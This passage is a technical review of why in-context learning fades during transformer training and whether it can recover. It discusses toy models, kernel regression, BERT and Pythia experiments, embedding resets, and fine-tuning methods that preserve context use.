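After fading, b, c and d have reached their true values, so L2 is zero. The first term disappears, leaving only the force that shrinks a, so more training on the same data would remove any remaining ICL. If a is already zero, it stays there because the loss is at its minimum of zero.

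This agrees with the very long run of the two-layer network, but not with the return of ICL in the variant with MLPs. That variant must differ from the model somehow, perhaps in that CIWL never became good enough to remove the pull towards ICL.

### What ICL-only data would do

The second inference concerns data that only ICL can solve. CIWL can't reduce the loss on such data, so the natural change to the model is to replace the product of errors with L1 alone. The pull on a is then

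2(b·b\*)(c·c\*)a\* − 2‖b‖²‖c‖²a

where b·b\* is the sum of the products of matching entries. If b and c are at their true values, this simplifies to

2‖b\*‖²‖c\*‖²(a\* − a)

which points straight from a to its target. A faded network would therefore start to improve immediately.

In a new network, b and c are random. If their entries and those of the true vectors come from a standard normal distribution, ‖b\*‖² is about 20, while b·b\* is typically only about √20, or 4.5, in size. The same holds for c, so the factor that pulls a toward a\* is typically about 20 in size instead of 400. In half of all cases, it is also negative and pushes a away. Meanwhile, the second term still shrinks a at full strength. When a is close to zero, b and c get hardly any signal either, which produces a long plateau like the one in the real network.

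If competition for the first layer continues during retraining, the model also suggests that CIWL would weaken slowly. With α at 0.1, a would settle about 9% short of its target while d was still intact. The vector d would then shrink, because it does not reduce the loss on the new data. If each squared norm is divided by its number of entries, as the paper seems to do, a recovers roughly a hundred times as fast as d shrinks. So brief retraining could restore ICL while leaving the stored associations almost intact.

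However, the revival would not last once training returned to the original data. The competition term would drive a to zero again, and quickly, since d would still be there. Retraining long enough to remove d would make ICL last longer afterwards, because CIWL would have to be learned again first.

The model may overstate how easily a network could recover ICL after a long period of CIWL. It assumes that the best b and c are the same for both strategies, so more training on CIWL can never make them less useful for ICL. In the real network, however, a second half taken from late in the CIWL-only run had specialised and no longer supported ICL when held fixed.

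### The prediction that was tested

Singh and colleagues used the model to look for training data on which ICL would last. When they set μ1 to zero in the simulation, ICL no longer faded. Perfect ICL then reduces the loss to zero by itself, so nothing pulls d towards its target and the competition term drives it to zero. In the model, the strategy that is learned faster persists if it also performs as well as the other in the long run.

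They then looked for what puts ICL at a disadvantage in the real network. CIWL matches the query to a label, which is always the same token. ICL matches it to an exemplar in the context, which is usually a different drawing of the same character. To remove this difficulty, they trained a network on sequences in which the relevant context exemplar was identical to the query. Each class still had 20 exemplars, so CIWL was no easier or harder than before.

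In the two-layer network, ICL emerged and stayed, with accuracy on the flip evaluator converging to 1. Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment with the 12-layer network, making all three relevant exemplars identical to the query, and flip accuracy showed no sign of declining. The evidence from this larger network is weaker, though, because ICL had not faded completely in the ordinary run used for comparison.

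The result supports the idea behind μ1 but doesn't confirm the rest of the model. Exact matches should also help if, as the researchers conjectured earlier, imprecise attention puts ICL at a disadvantage. The ICL that lasted may be less general than the ICL that usually fades, since a network trained only on identical pairs never has to recognise two different drawings as the same character.

The experiment shows only that identical exemplars can prevent fading, because the networks saw them from the start. The toy model suggests that the same data would not revive ICL. With μ1 at zero, the loss is zero either when ICL is perfect and d is zero, or when CIWL is perfect and a is zero. A faded network is already at the second solution, so training would not move it. A real network never reaches a loss of exactly zero, so it might still drift towards ICL, but nobody appears to have tried switching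 a faded network to identical exemplars.

### A model with separate circuits

Nguyen and Reddy built their simplified model on the opposite assumption, that ICL and memorisation use separate parts. Each item has a label of +1 or −1, and the query is a copy of one of N items in the context. The network adds two scores:

z = z_MLP + z_ATT

z_ATT = w × (sum of pⱼℓⱼ over the context items j)

pⱼ = exp(β xⱼ·x) / Σₖ exp(β xₖ·x)

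Here x is the query, xⱼ is an item in the context, and ℓⱼ is that item's label. The MLP receives only the query, so it can contribute only memorised labels. Attention contributes ICL, which depends on how sharply attention focuses on the matching item (β) and how strongly the copied label counts (w). The network gives the label +1 a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Early in training, when w and β are small, they change according to

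dw/dt = (c₁/N)(e^β − c₂w)

dβ/dt = (c₁/N)we^β

The factor c₁ is the average probability that the MLP gives to the wrong label. It starts at about 1/2 and falls towards zero as the MLP memorises, which slows the growth of both w and β. The other factor, c₂, also depends on the MLP and rises from about 1/2 to 1. Memorisation therefore competes with ICL only by reducing the error left for ICL to correct.

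The two numbers also reinforce each other. Copying a label is more useful when attention finds the right item, and finding the right item is more useful when the network copies its label. Growth is slow at first and then very fast. If w starts at zero, β starts at a small value β₀ and the MLP can't memorise anything, the time to acquire ICL is approximately

t = N√(2π) × e^(−β₀)

The timing depends exponentially on β₀, so small differences between starting weights can change it greatly. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 100 full networks for each context length and found the expected long tail of networks that learned slowly. The median time also rose in proportion to N, as the formula implies.

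If the MLP can memorise, ICL has to form before too little error remains. Nguyen and Reddy found that the time separate MLPs need to memorise K items grows as about K^0.7. From this they predicted that the smallest K at which ICL appears grows as N^1.43, and in the full network they measured an exponent of 1.41. The model therefore predicts quite well when ICL forms, which gives some reason to trust its equations for relearning.

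### How leftover attention would speed up relearning

After ICL forms in this model, it fades only if a penalty acts on the attention weights. For a penalty of λw²/2 on w alone, Nguyen and Reddy show that w follows the solution of

w × e^w = c₃/λ

where c₃ is close to 1 before the MLP has memorised anything and falls as it memorises. For λ = 0.001, w is about 5.2 when c₃ is 1, about 0.57 when c₃ is 0.001 and about 0.01 when c₃ is 0.00001. ICL fades when c₃ has fallen to about the size of λ.

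A faded network of this kind would not recover on the original data. The MLP already gives almost all the probability to the correct labels, so c₁ is close to zero and neither w nor β can grow. The toy model led to the same conclusion, although here the two strategies share nothing.

On ICL-only data, the situation is different. A memorising MLP still gives confident answers for new items, but they are wrong half the time, so c₁ returns to 1/2, the same value as in a new network. The remaining difference lies in the starting values of w and β. Nguyen and Reddy's derivation includes a more general formula for a nonzero starting w, from which we can calculate how much any leftovers would help:

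| Leftover β | Leftover w | Relearning time compared with a new network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 42% |
| 1 | 0 | 37% |

The comparison assumes that a new network starts with both numbers at zero. The percentages are estimates because the formula is accurate only for small starting values, and those in the last row are already large enough to make it less accurate. The percentages also cover only the time until attention starts working. The network then has to overcome the MLP's confident wrong answers, a problem a new network does not have.

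How much β remains depends on which parameters the penalty covers. In the mathematical analysis it acts only on w, so nothing reduces β. Attention would still find the matching item, but the network would hardly use its label. Recovery could then be very fast, because the factor 1/N disappears from the equation for w once β is large enough for attention to rest almost entirely on the matching item. If the MLP's scores had a size of 5, w would match them after about 12 units of the model's time, whereas a new network with 100 items in its context would need about 250 units to acquire ICL.

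In their simulations, however, Nguyen and Reddy penalised β as well, with a strength of 0.001. Once the MLP has memorised the labels, β would halve about every 690 time units. If it began at 8, it would take about 2,800 units to fall to 0.5, the value in the third row of the table. In this model, the speedup would therefore shrink the longer retraining was delayed after ICL faded, and would eventually disappear.

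### What a network without earlier ICL would show

The models of Singh and colleagues and of Nguyen and Reddy both allow a faded network to learn ICL faster than a new one, but for different reasons. In the toy model, the advantage comes from b and c, which CIWL also needs. A network that learned only CIWL would have the same b and c as the faded network, and its a would also be close to zero, so it should learn ICL just as fast.

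In Nguyen and Reddy's model, a network that had only memorised would have no leftover w or β. It should learn ICL no faster than a new network, and perhaps more slowly because of its MLP's confident answers. If a faded network learned ICL faster than the memorising one, that would be a trace of its earlier ICL. Comparing faded networks with networks that never had ICL could therefore also show which model describes a given network better.

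Evidence from the network each model was built for supports that model. In the image task, the layer swaps and the training runs with inherited weights support the assumption of shared parts. Nguyen and Reddy tested their assumption of separate parts by deriving a relation between the losses on the ICL and IWL tests. When ICL is strong, its loss is about e^(−w). An IWL sequence contains no copy of the query, so attention falls on some other item and the network copies that item's label, which is wrong half the time. This gives an average loss of about w/2, so the IWL loss should be about −½ times the logarithm of the ICL loss. They derived a corresponding relation for the period after fading, and runs in which ICL faded followed the predictions closely.

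The two models could therefore both be right, but for different networks. Whether circuits share parts may depend on the architecture and the task. An attention-only network has to use its heads for both jobs, whereas larger networks have MLPs and many heads, and could fall anywhere between the two models.

### A gate between two predictors

In a third approach, fading is a change in which predictor the network uses. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, combine two predictors with a gate. (The first author is Bryan Chan; Stephanie Chan led the 2022 experiments.) The model's prediction is

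s × g(query) + (1 − s) × h(context, query)

The predictor g stores a separate answer for each query and ignores the context. The predictor h averages the labels in the context, giving more weight to examples that resemble the query. The gate s lies between 0 and 1 and can vary by input.

The memorising predictor g gets closer to the best possible answer with each new sample of a query, and its excess error falls roughly as log(n)/n after n samples. The in-context predictor h keeps some error whenever the context contains irrelevant labels, because its average always gives them some weight. ICL is therefore better for rare classes and early in training, but memorisation can overtake it later.

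Choosing the right predictor requires information about how each one would perform on new data, which training doesn't provide directly. Chan and colleagues address this using regret, the total loss during training minus the total loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight. They show that if the update rules for g and the gate have regret that grows more slowly than the number of samples, the average loss approaches that of the best memorised predictor or falls below it. Ordinary gradient descent meets this condition in their setting.

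They tested the theory on vectors from five common and five rare classes. The context contained one labelled example, which was relevant 90% of the time. A small two-layer transformer used the context at first but lost this ability as the training set grew, and lost it sooner for the common classes. When they added enough noise to the vectors to make memorising unreliable, in-context learning lasted. Both results agree with the theory.

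An experiment on Omniglot contradicted the theory. With heavy noise, networks trained only to memorise never did better than networks trained only with relevant contexts, yet the ordinary transformer lost ICL as data increased. The theory also does not predict what happens when both strategies can solve the task perfectly. When every context was relevant, ICL lasted for millions of steps on the artificial vectors but weakened on Omniglot without disappearing.

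Taken literally, this model implies that ICL remains fully recoverable after it fades. In the training procedure that Chan and colleagues analyse, each predictor learns from its own error, even when the gate doesn't use its output. So h gets no worse when the gate stops using it, and changing the gate would restore ICL at once. But the theory assumes these separate errors, whereas a real transformer trains on the error of its combined answer. A component that no longer affects that answer gets almost no training signal and can decay or take on another role. The first layer of the two-layer image network took on another role, so a change in a gate can't fully explain why ICL faded there.

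### Loss against complexity

The theory in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* also mixes two predictors, but with a single weight for the whole network. The researchers trained transformers on three kinds of task. In the first, the network estimates the proportions of coloured balls in an urn from a series of draws. In the second, it infers a linear relation between inputs and outputs from noisy examples. The third is a version of Nguyen and Reddy's labelling task with noisy copies.

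For each task, they worked out the best predictions for someone who knows exactly which urns, relations or items appear in training, and for someone who knows only the general distribution they come from. The first is the memorising predictor and the second is the generalising one. The log odds in favour of memorising after N training steps are

η = γN^(1−r) × (loss advantage of memorising) − (extra complexity of memorising)

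The network's predicted output is then a weighted average, with a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−η)) on the memorising predictor. The constants γ and r control how fast evidence from the data accumulates. The researchers estimated each predictor's complexity by compressing the code and data it needs, and raised the result to a power that they also fitted. The complexity term dominates early in training and favours generalising, but the loss term later overtakes it and generalisation fades.

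With these three fitted constants, the model closely reproduced the outputs of transformers across many training lengths and numbers of tasks. The predicted weight had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the networks' measured position between the two predictors in each of the three settings. The theory also predicts that the time until fading grows more than proportionally with the number of training tasks, and that fading might never happen if there are so many tasks that memorising them gives no further advantage.

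The weight on the generalising predictor becomes small but never reaches zero. At η = 5 it is about 0.7%. The theory describes outputs and doesn't use the network's parameters, so we can't conclude that 0.7% of a circuit survives, or that an intact circuit contributes 0.7% of the answer. The researchers also fitted the theory to sequences from the training tasks and left new tasks, which tests of surviving ICL rely on, for later work.

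The theory doesn't cover a change of data either. If the accumulated evidence carried over, a network trained far beyond the point of fading would need more contrary evidence, and so more time, to generalise again, even if its generalising circuit were undamaged. The suppressed grammar rules similarly took longer to return while their representations were still almost intact.

### Two thresholds for the number of tasks

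Gibson and colleagues found two thresholds in their Markov task, in which the network predicts the next state of one of K chains. Below the first threshold, the network memorises the chains before it can learn the general method, which uses pairs of neighbouring states. Above it, the network learns the general method first. They attribute this threshold to a race between circuits, similar to the one in Nguyen and Reddy's model.

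Between the thresholds, the general method appears and later fades. Its lifetime grows as K approaches the second threshold, K₂\*:

lifetime ∝ 1/(K₂\* − K)²

Halving the distance to K₂\* therefore makes the general method last about four times as long. Above K₂\*, Gibson and colleagues expect the method to last indefinitely, because the network can no longer represent individual chains well enough to retrieve them. They base this hypothesis of an upper boundary on how the lifetimes grow and on an analysis of which chains the network memorises.

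The first layer still collects pairs of neighbouring states after the general method has faded, so recovery would mainly require the second layer to relearn its matching step. Researchers could try to retrain such a network by adding new chains until their number exceeds the second threshold, K₂\*, above which the network can no longer memorise them all. The network might then return to the general method, but this is an inference from networks that trained on a fixed set of chains throughout.

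### Fading as the end of underfitting

Turnbull and Simon (2026) argue in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* that fading can happen without the contest between two strategies that the theories so far all describe. They studied kernel regression, which predicts the answer for a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. The measure of similarity is fixed in advance, so the method can't develop internal features or circuits.

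In their task, each context contains noisy examples of a linear relation, and the training data come from a limited set of these relations. As the number of training contexts grows, kernel regression first learns the average relation. It then learns simple polynomial terms, up to degree three, that come close to the best general solution and also work for new relations. Finally, it learns higher-degree terms, which move its predictions towards the nearest relation in the training set. Error on the training relations falls throughout, while error on new ones falls and then rises.

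Turnbull and Simon conclude that generalising on this task is underfitting, because the general solution is approximately a simplified version of the memorising one. Their theoretical curves match experiments with up to 50,000 training contexts, but are untested beyond that. They also trained transformers on sets with the same number of relations but without the statistical detail that the higher-degree terms depend on. This substantially delayed memorisation.

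On this account, the simple terms remain in the solution after in-context learning fades, and the higher-degree terms only add to them. We could therefore restore in-context learning by cancelling the higher-degree terms, perhaps by retraining on many new relations. This is an inference, but it follows quite directly from how kernel regression builds up its solution.

This account is harder to apply to the image task. When two labels are swapped in the context, ICL and CIWL give opposite answers, and CIWL isn't obviously a more detailed version of ICL. In the two-layer network, the first-layer heads also stopped attending to the previous token, so part of the earlier computation was replaced rather than refined. Still, Turnbull and Simon's theory shows that a rise and fall in accuracy on new tasks isn't enough to infer that one circuit has displaced another.

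## Fading and recovery in language models

A language model can usually answer from either its context or what it has stored about words. Researchers can't give every word a new meaning in each sentence, the way they redraw labels in ICL-only data, but they can remove what the model has stored about a particular word. In *Dual Process Learning*, Suraj Anand and three colleagues at Brown University use this method to look for fading in language models. They also report a fine-tuning experiment that at first looks like a recovery.

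### Structural and conditional ICL

A language model looks up each token's first vector in its embedding matrix, a table with one row per token. That vector is the same in every sentence, so everything in it comes from the weights. Anand and colleagues replace it with a random vector at one or more positions and check whether the model can still do the task:

conditional ICL: predict y from positions p₁ … pₙ and embeddings z₁ … zₙ

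structural ICL: predict y from the same input, with a random vector in place of zᵢ at the chosen positions i

Conditional ICL is the ordinary kind, in which the model can use both the context and what it knows about each word. In structural ICL, the model has to rely on the form of the sentence or task. For example, an English speaker who reads "the gluck is wug" can infer that "gluck" is a noun without having seen the word before. A model can have conditional ICL without structural ICL.

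The distinction matters somewhat in practice because real vocabularies contain tokens that almost never occur in training. Their embeddings stay close to their random starting values, and models that otherwise perform well can produce bizarre output when asked to repeat one of these tokens.

The test is also harsher than the image task, where an unfamiliar character still passes through the image encoder and gets a vector of the usual sort. A random embedding may be unlike anything a trained model's later layers have received. A model that fails the test may have stopped using the context, or it may still use it but be disrupted by the unusual vector.

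### Parts of speech in MultiBERT

The MultiBERTs are published BERT models, which learn to fill in masked words, with checkpoints from throughout their training. Anand and colleagues used three, trained with different random seeds, and tested how well the models' internal vectors indicated whether a word was a noun or an adjective.

They trained a separate linear probe for each layer and checkpoint on sentences from a standard annotated collection. They then tested the probes on sentences such as "The dog is happy", using either the 1,500 most frequent nouns and adjectives or the 1,500 least frequent. In a second version they swapped the words ("The happy is dog"), so that word order and stored knowledge disagreed. In a third version they filled both slots with random embeddings.

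With random embeddings, accuracy at layer 7, where probes did best on ordinary text, rose sharply early in training and dropped to chance by the end. The other layers also ended near chance. The middle layers showed the most structural ICL at the start, while accuracy in the very early and very late layers never rose much above chance.

On ordinary sentences, layer 7 was at first much better than the embeddings alone, but this advantage later became negligible. It faded sooner for common words, whose embeddings receive more updates. On the swapped sentences, the vectors increasingly indicated each word's usual part of speech rather than the one suggested by its position.

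These curves resemble the fading of ICL in the image task, but they are weaker evidence of fading. Layer 7's advantage can shrink because the embeddings get better, even if the model uses context as well as before. The swapped sentences also have no obviously correct answer, since many readers would still call "dog" a noun in "The happy is dog".

The probes may also miss information the models still have, because each was trained on real words at its own checkpoint. Late in training, those words' vectors probably contain both a stored part of speech and one inferred from context. A probe that relies on the stored information will fail on random tokens even if the inferred information is intact. Training new probes on random tokens would show whether it is still there. Without that control, the MultiBERT result establishes that the models changed how they represent parts of speech, but only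 suggests that they lost an ability.

### A syllogism in Pythia-1.4B

The same researchers also ran a test that doesn't need a probe on Pythia-1.4B, a model with 1.4 billion parameters that predicts the next token. The prompt gives the two premises of a syllogism, that all X are Y and that all Y are Z, and ends with "Therefore, all X are". The correct continuation is Z, and accuracy measures whether the model favors Z over Y. In the ordinary version, X, Y and Z are letters of the alphabet. In the structural version, an unseen token replaces only X. This shouldn't affect the answer, because the argument doesn't depend on what X means.

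Anand and colleagues tested checkpoints 5,000 steps apart, up to step 141,000. Accuracy with letters climbed until it was almost perfect, while accuracy with the unseen token rose early and then fell below chance.

A model that could make nothing of the unseen token should be right about half the time, so a score below chance means this model systematically preferred Y. It did so possibly because Y followed "X are" earlier in the prompt, and simply continuing the repeated text would produce Y again. If so, the later model still copies from the context and has lost only the further step from Y to Z when X is unfamiliar. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, but a model that behaved this way would score low on structural ICL while still using its context.

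Pythia therefore shows a clearer rise and fall than MultiBERT, and does so on a task the model has to answer itself. It also shows that structural ICL can disappear while performance on the ordinary form of the same task keeps improving.

### Resetting the embeddings

To study the cause, Anand and colleagues built a small artificial language. Each sequence contains a noun, an adjective and the word "is", in one of two orders, followed by a query. If the query is the noun, the model has to output the adjective and then the noun twice. For example, after "is happy dog", the query "dog" should produce "happy dog dog". If the query is the adjective, the model has to output it three times. The model therefore has to identify the query's part of speech and copy words from the sequence in the right pattern.

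The vocabulary has 10,000 tokens, and 10% of them can be either a noun or an adjective. A model that uses the context of the sentence can always be right, whereas one that relies only on each word's stored part of speech can reach at most 95%. No in-context solution appeared without the ambiguous words, which put memorising at this small disadvantage. The researchers left these words out of their tests, so either strategy could score 100%.

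A six-layer BERT-style network learned structural ICL early and then lost it, whether the words were equally common or followed a skewed distribution, and even when half of all words were ambiguous. Conditional ICL mostly survived, particularly for rare words. But when the distribution was strongly skewed, with a Zipf exponent of 1.5, the network memorised the common words and eventually lost all ICL. It then failed on rare words, although overall accuracy stayed high because those words seldom appeared.

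Structural ICL may have faded because the embeddings came to encode part of speech. During ordinary training, nouns and adjectives formed separate clusters, far from the region where random vectors lie. Structural ICL disappeared at about the time a probe could first identify part of speech from the embeddings. The later layers could then use these embeddings, and training never required them to handle any others.

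Active forgetting, a method that other researchers had developed to make it easier to add languages to a model, keeps the network from relying for long on parts of speech stored in word embeddings. Every k steps, training replaces the whole embedding matrix with new random values and leaves the other weights alone, so the network has to get a word's part of speech from the sentence. Anand and colleagues tried k values of 100, 1,000 and 5,000 and chose 1,000. Accuracy on random tokens became almost perfect, including on random vectors that had never appeared during training, but the network no longer favored stored parts of speech even for common words. With the most skewed distribution, it took almost 60,000 steps to start favoring context for common words, and its accuracy dropped more sharply after each reset.

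Losing in-weights learning is a serious drawback in language, where the context often doesn't contain the answer. Temporary forgetting is meant to avoid this loss by resetting the embeddings every k steps for the first N steps of training, then letting them learn normally. By then, the rest of the network can work out parts of speech from the sentence, and common words can acquire useful embeddings without destroying this ability. A small N preserved structural ICL only sometimes, and a very large N had the same effect as never stopping the resets.

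| Training on the skewed distribution (exponent 1.5) | Random tokens | Rare words | Common words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Fails | Fails | Memorised |
| Stronger weight decay | Fails | Little or no improvement | Memorised |
| Active forgetting | Almost perfect | Almost perfect | Uses the context |
| Temporary forgetting | Almost perfect | Almost perfect | Memorised |

The researchers included weight decay because L2 regularization had kept ICL from fading in the image task. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 made little or no difference here. The published plot shows only these two strengths, so another might do better. But there is good reason to expect weight decay to fail, because it penalizes stored associations without training the later layers on random vectors, as resetting the embeddings does.

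They found much the same pattern in a four-layer network that predicts the next token, using a version of the few-shot label task with learned token embeddings instead of images. Structural ICL disappeared abruptly while conditional ICL persisted. Resets every 500 steps preserved structural ICL and eliminated IWL. Resets every 1,000 steps for the first 8,000 steps also preserved structural ICL, and the network still used stored labels for common tokens about 90% as much as under ordinary training.

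Anand and colleagues conclude that active forgetting "recovers" structural ICL. In the stricter sense of that word, their pretraining experiments show prevention, because the resets began at the start of training rather than after the ability had gone. Temporary forgetting adds to the earlier evidence on prevention because the ability lasted after the resets stopped, within the runs they report, while a weight penalty has only been shown to work while it is applied.

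### Fine-tuning GPT-2 on random embeddings

In their last experiment, they trained a pretrained language model, GPT-2 large (774 million parameters), for another 2,000 steps on sentences from Wikipedia. At each step they gave about 10% of the tokens random embeddings, and after the update they restored the embedding matrix to its original values. They call this probabilistic temporary forgetting. Only the rest of the network changed, learning to process tokens with random embeddings.

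Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text with random embeddings raised accuracy on the syllogism task with an unseen token from 0.02 to 0.927. Accuracy with ordinary letters fell only slightly, from 0.933 to 0.923. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text without random embeddings left accuracy on unseen tokens well below chance, so the improvement depended on the random embeddings.

The result is striking because the model was fine-tuned on encyclopaedia sentences, not syllogisms. GPT-2 could already complete the syllogism with letters, and fine-tuning enabled it to do so with an unfamiliar X. It probably reused the mechanism it had for letters, though nobody checked which attention heads were involved.

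The GPT-2 experiment shows that short training can induce structural ICL in a finished language model, but it doesn't show that the model regained an ability it once had. Anand and colleagues tested no checkpoints from GPT-2 large's pretraining, so there is no evidence that it ever had structural ICL on this task. Pythia-1.4B did have it for a while, but Pythia is a different model with different training data, and they didn't test whether fine-tuning could restore the ability in it.

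Even if the model's history were known, the speed of the improvement would be hard to interpret. GPT-2 started at an accuracy of 0.02, which means it almost always preferred Y to Z. Training may have needed only to weaken this wrong preference in a model that could already do the reasoning. A model that had never had structural ICL might improve just as quickly, provided it could complete the syllogism with letters.

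The small artificial language would allow a much better test. Researchers could let structural ICL fade under ordinary training and only then begin resetting the embeddings. They could compare this network with a new one that receives the same resets from the start, and with one first trained on a vocabulary with no ambiguous words. The last network would have memorised parts of speech without ever developing an in-context solution, so it would show how much of any advantage the first network had over the new one came from general knowledge of the language. The paper contains all the parts of this experiment, but its resets always begin at step zero.

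### Few-shot accuracy that keeps rising

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints each. Few-shot accuracy, which measures how well a model learns from examples in its prompt, began to improve when induction heads appeared, around step 1,000, and kept rising gradually through the remaining 142,000 steps. They found no decline, though long pretraining should eventually cause one if fading worked in language models as it does in the image task.

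The induction heads did not all stay as they were. Yin and Steinhardt compared them with function vector heads, which write a summary of the task into the residual stream. To find these heads, they gave a model ten examples of a task, such as a word and its counterpart, and averaged each head's output over many such prompts. They then shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer showed what the task was, and inserted one head's average output:

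function vector score = (output for the correct answer with the average inserted) − (output for the correct answer without it)

A high score means that the head's output alone determines which task the model does. The test for induction heads was the usual one, which measures attention on repeated random sequences.

Function vector heads appeared around step 16,000, much later than induction heads. Many began with high induction scores, which declined as their function vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt never saw a change in the other direction. They suggest that induction is a step toward a more effective way of using examples, but also consider that such heads may perform several functions and merely be split among more of them later. They think the second explanation is less likely because heads with high function vector scores and low induction scores are important for accuracy.

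To measure how much each type of head mattered, they replaced selected heads' outputs with the heads' averages over all tasks. Removing function vector heads this way considerably reduced few-shot accuracy. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads but keeping the strongest function vector heads did little more harm than removing random heads. They ran these tests on 12 models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2.

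In the two-layer image network, Singh and colleagues could track ICL by measuring the heads' induction strength. In a language model, induction strength could fall while ICL improved, because the heads had switched to a different mechanism for ICL. In the search for remnants of faded ICL, a fall in induction strength is therefore evidence of fading only if few-shot accuracy also falls.

Two researchers could also disagree about whether the same model's ICL had changed if they used different measures. Olsson and colleagues measured ICL as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. This difference depended more on induction heads than on function vector heads in all but the smaller models, while few-shot accuracy showed the opposite pattern.

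Some kinds of fading are also compatible with Yin and Steinhardt's rising curves. Their few-shot tasks use real words, so a model can score higher by learning more words, without relying more on its examples. Scores could therefore rise even as the model shifts towards stored knowledge, much as training loss fell during that shift in the image task. Measuring the shift would require testing every checkpoint with prompts whose examples contradict what the model has learned.

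Both lines of work tested Pythia-1.4B, whose few-shot accuracy on natural-language tasks rose during the same training in which its accuracy on syllogisms with an unseen token collapsed. This suggests that language models can lose one narrow form of ICL without losing the broader ability. It has not been confirmed that the broader ability rises and then goes through a long decline on unchanged data in these models, as ICL does in the image task. Pretraining on text also favours ICL more than the image task does, because text constantly introduces names and facts that the model can't have memorised.

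### Fine-tuning that overrides the context

Loss of ICL is easier to find after fine-tuning, in which researchers deliberately change the training data. Bryan Chan and colleagues, who proposed the gate between a memorising and an in-context predictor, tested the idea on Gemini Nano 1, a Google language model with 1.8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on eight questions about where a person lives, four with real names and cities and four with invented ones. The answers could not be worked out from the prompts, so the model had to memorise them. It learned all four real pairs and two of the invented ones.

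The researchers then put a different answer in the prompt. For example, they stated that Kaitlyn lives in Kjheergg, an invented city, and asked where she lives. The original model answered "Kjheergg" for all eight people. The fine-tuned model did so for four, gave the memorised city for two, and gave a name that was neither, such as "Kjee", for the other two. For Kaitlyn, the probability of "Kjheergg" fell from almost 100% to about 8%, while that of the memorised city, "Kingston", rose to about 89%.

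Like the flip evaluator, this test sets a stored association against the context. It shows that memorising can override ICL in a real language model, which agrees with the gating theory. But the researchers didn't test the model on people outside the fine-tuning set, where no stored answer competes. The model might have followed the prompt perfectly for everyone else, in which case its general ability would be undamaged.

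Small changes to the prompt affected the fine-tuned model's answers. When Toronto replaced the invented city, the model nearly always followed the prompt. When a remark about the weather came between the statement and the question, the memorised answers became much less probable, although the model still gave the memorised city for one invented name. The weights were the same in every case, so at least some of the ability to answer from the context must have survived fine-tuning.

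In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) change the prompts to recover abilities that fine-tuning had suppressed. Recovery through a prompt is better evidence that an ability survived than recovery through retraining, because the weights stay the same and the network cannot have relearned it. The network had kept what it needed for the ability but was choosing a different response. This also fits the slow loss of unused representations that Luo and colleagues saw in their grammar experiments.

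Unlike the fine-tuned language models, the faded two-layer image network did not recover when its "prompt" changed. The ICL evaluator already uses labels that don't compete with the trained ones, and the network still scored at chance at the end of training. Some other input might do better, but the shift in the network's first-layer attention makes that doubtful. Prompt-based recovery in fine-tuned language models therefore doesn't show whether in-context learning can be revived after it fades gradually. Bryan Chan and colleagues also didn't try to restore their model's behaviour through training.

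Fine-tuning can also reduce a model's use of context even when every training prompt contains examples. *Contrast Matters* (2026) describes 32 configurations of four open language models, fine-tuned with examples in their prompts for translation, database queries and a related parsing task. Models trained with randomly chosen examples later gained little from closely related ones. Models trained only with examples similar to the target did worse on targets that had no similar examples, and became more inclined to copy answers. Mixing similar and dissimilar examples avoided both problems. As in the image task, how a network learns to use its context depends on how useful that context was during training. The examples were mixed during fine-tuning, so this is again a way to prevent the loss.

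### Protecting the matching step

Changing the data is not the only way to protect ICL during fine-tuning. Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, limit which weights can change. They first analysed a single attention layer without the usual softmax, the step that turns matches into weights adding up to one. Its task is to predict a number y from a vector x of length d:

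y = θ·x + noise

Here θ defines the task. Pretraining uses many tasks, so the layer learns to infer θ from examples in the context. Fine-tuning then teaches it a single task, θ₀, using prompts without examples.

If all the weights can change, one best solution for these prompts discards the comparison between the new input and the examples. The layer then outputs a plain average over every position in the prompt:

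prediction = average of (θ₀·xᵢ + yᵢ/w)

The constant w can be any positive number, and y counts as zero at the position of the new input. Without examples, that position is the only one and the prediction is θ₀·x, which is exactly right. With many examples, positive and negative terms cancel and the prediction approaches zero. The layer now does worse with examples than without them, even on the task it was fine-tuned for.

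Lee and colleagues compared this with fine-tuning only the value matrix, which determines what attention passes on, and freezing the query and key weights that find matches. With many examples and the best setting of the remaining free constant, the prediction becomes

θ·x + θ₀·x/(d + 4)

The first term is the correct answer, inferred from the context. The second is a small bias towards the fine-tuned task that shrinks as d grows. The tradeoff is a somewhat higher error on prompts without examples.

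They found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter language model, which they fine-tuned to answer humanities questions without examples. Training all the weights improved its accuracy without examples but reduced it when the prompt contained seven examples. Training only the value matrices improved accuracy without examples by a similar amount and preserved accuracy with examples. Adding a training loss for prompts with examples further improved accuracy on humanities questions but reduced few-shot accuracy on science and technology questions.

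The humanities test is only loosely related to ICL as the image task defines it. The seven examples show the form of the questions, but the model still has to know the answer to the eighth question. A fall in accuracy might therefore come from a disturbed response to longer prompts. Lee and colleagues treat this experiment as supporting evidence for their theory, partly because the model had probably already been trained to follow instructions.

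Freezing the matching weights is prevention, but the equations also indicate what would happen if someone put them back afterwards. Combining the fully fine-tuned value weights with the original query and key weights would give, with many examples,

θ·x + w × θ₀·x

The layer would again infer the task from its context, with a bias that depends on w. In the experiment, d was 5 and the trained layer matched the theory with w at about 0.52. With these values, the avoidable part of the error on the fine-tuned task would fall to about 27% of its level before the swap. This calculation parallels the layer swaps in the image network. Because Qwen's original weights are public, the same swap could be tried on it by restoring the original queries and keys in the fully fine-tuned model, then measuring its few-shot accuracy on tasks it can only answer from the examples.
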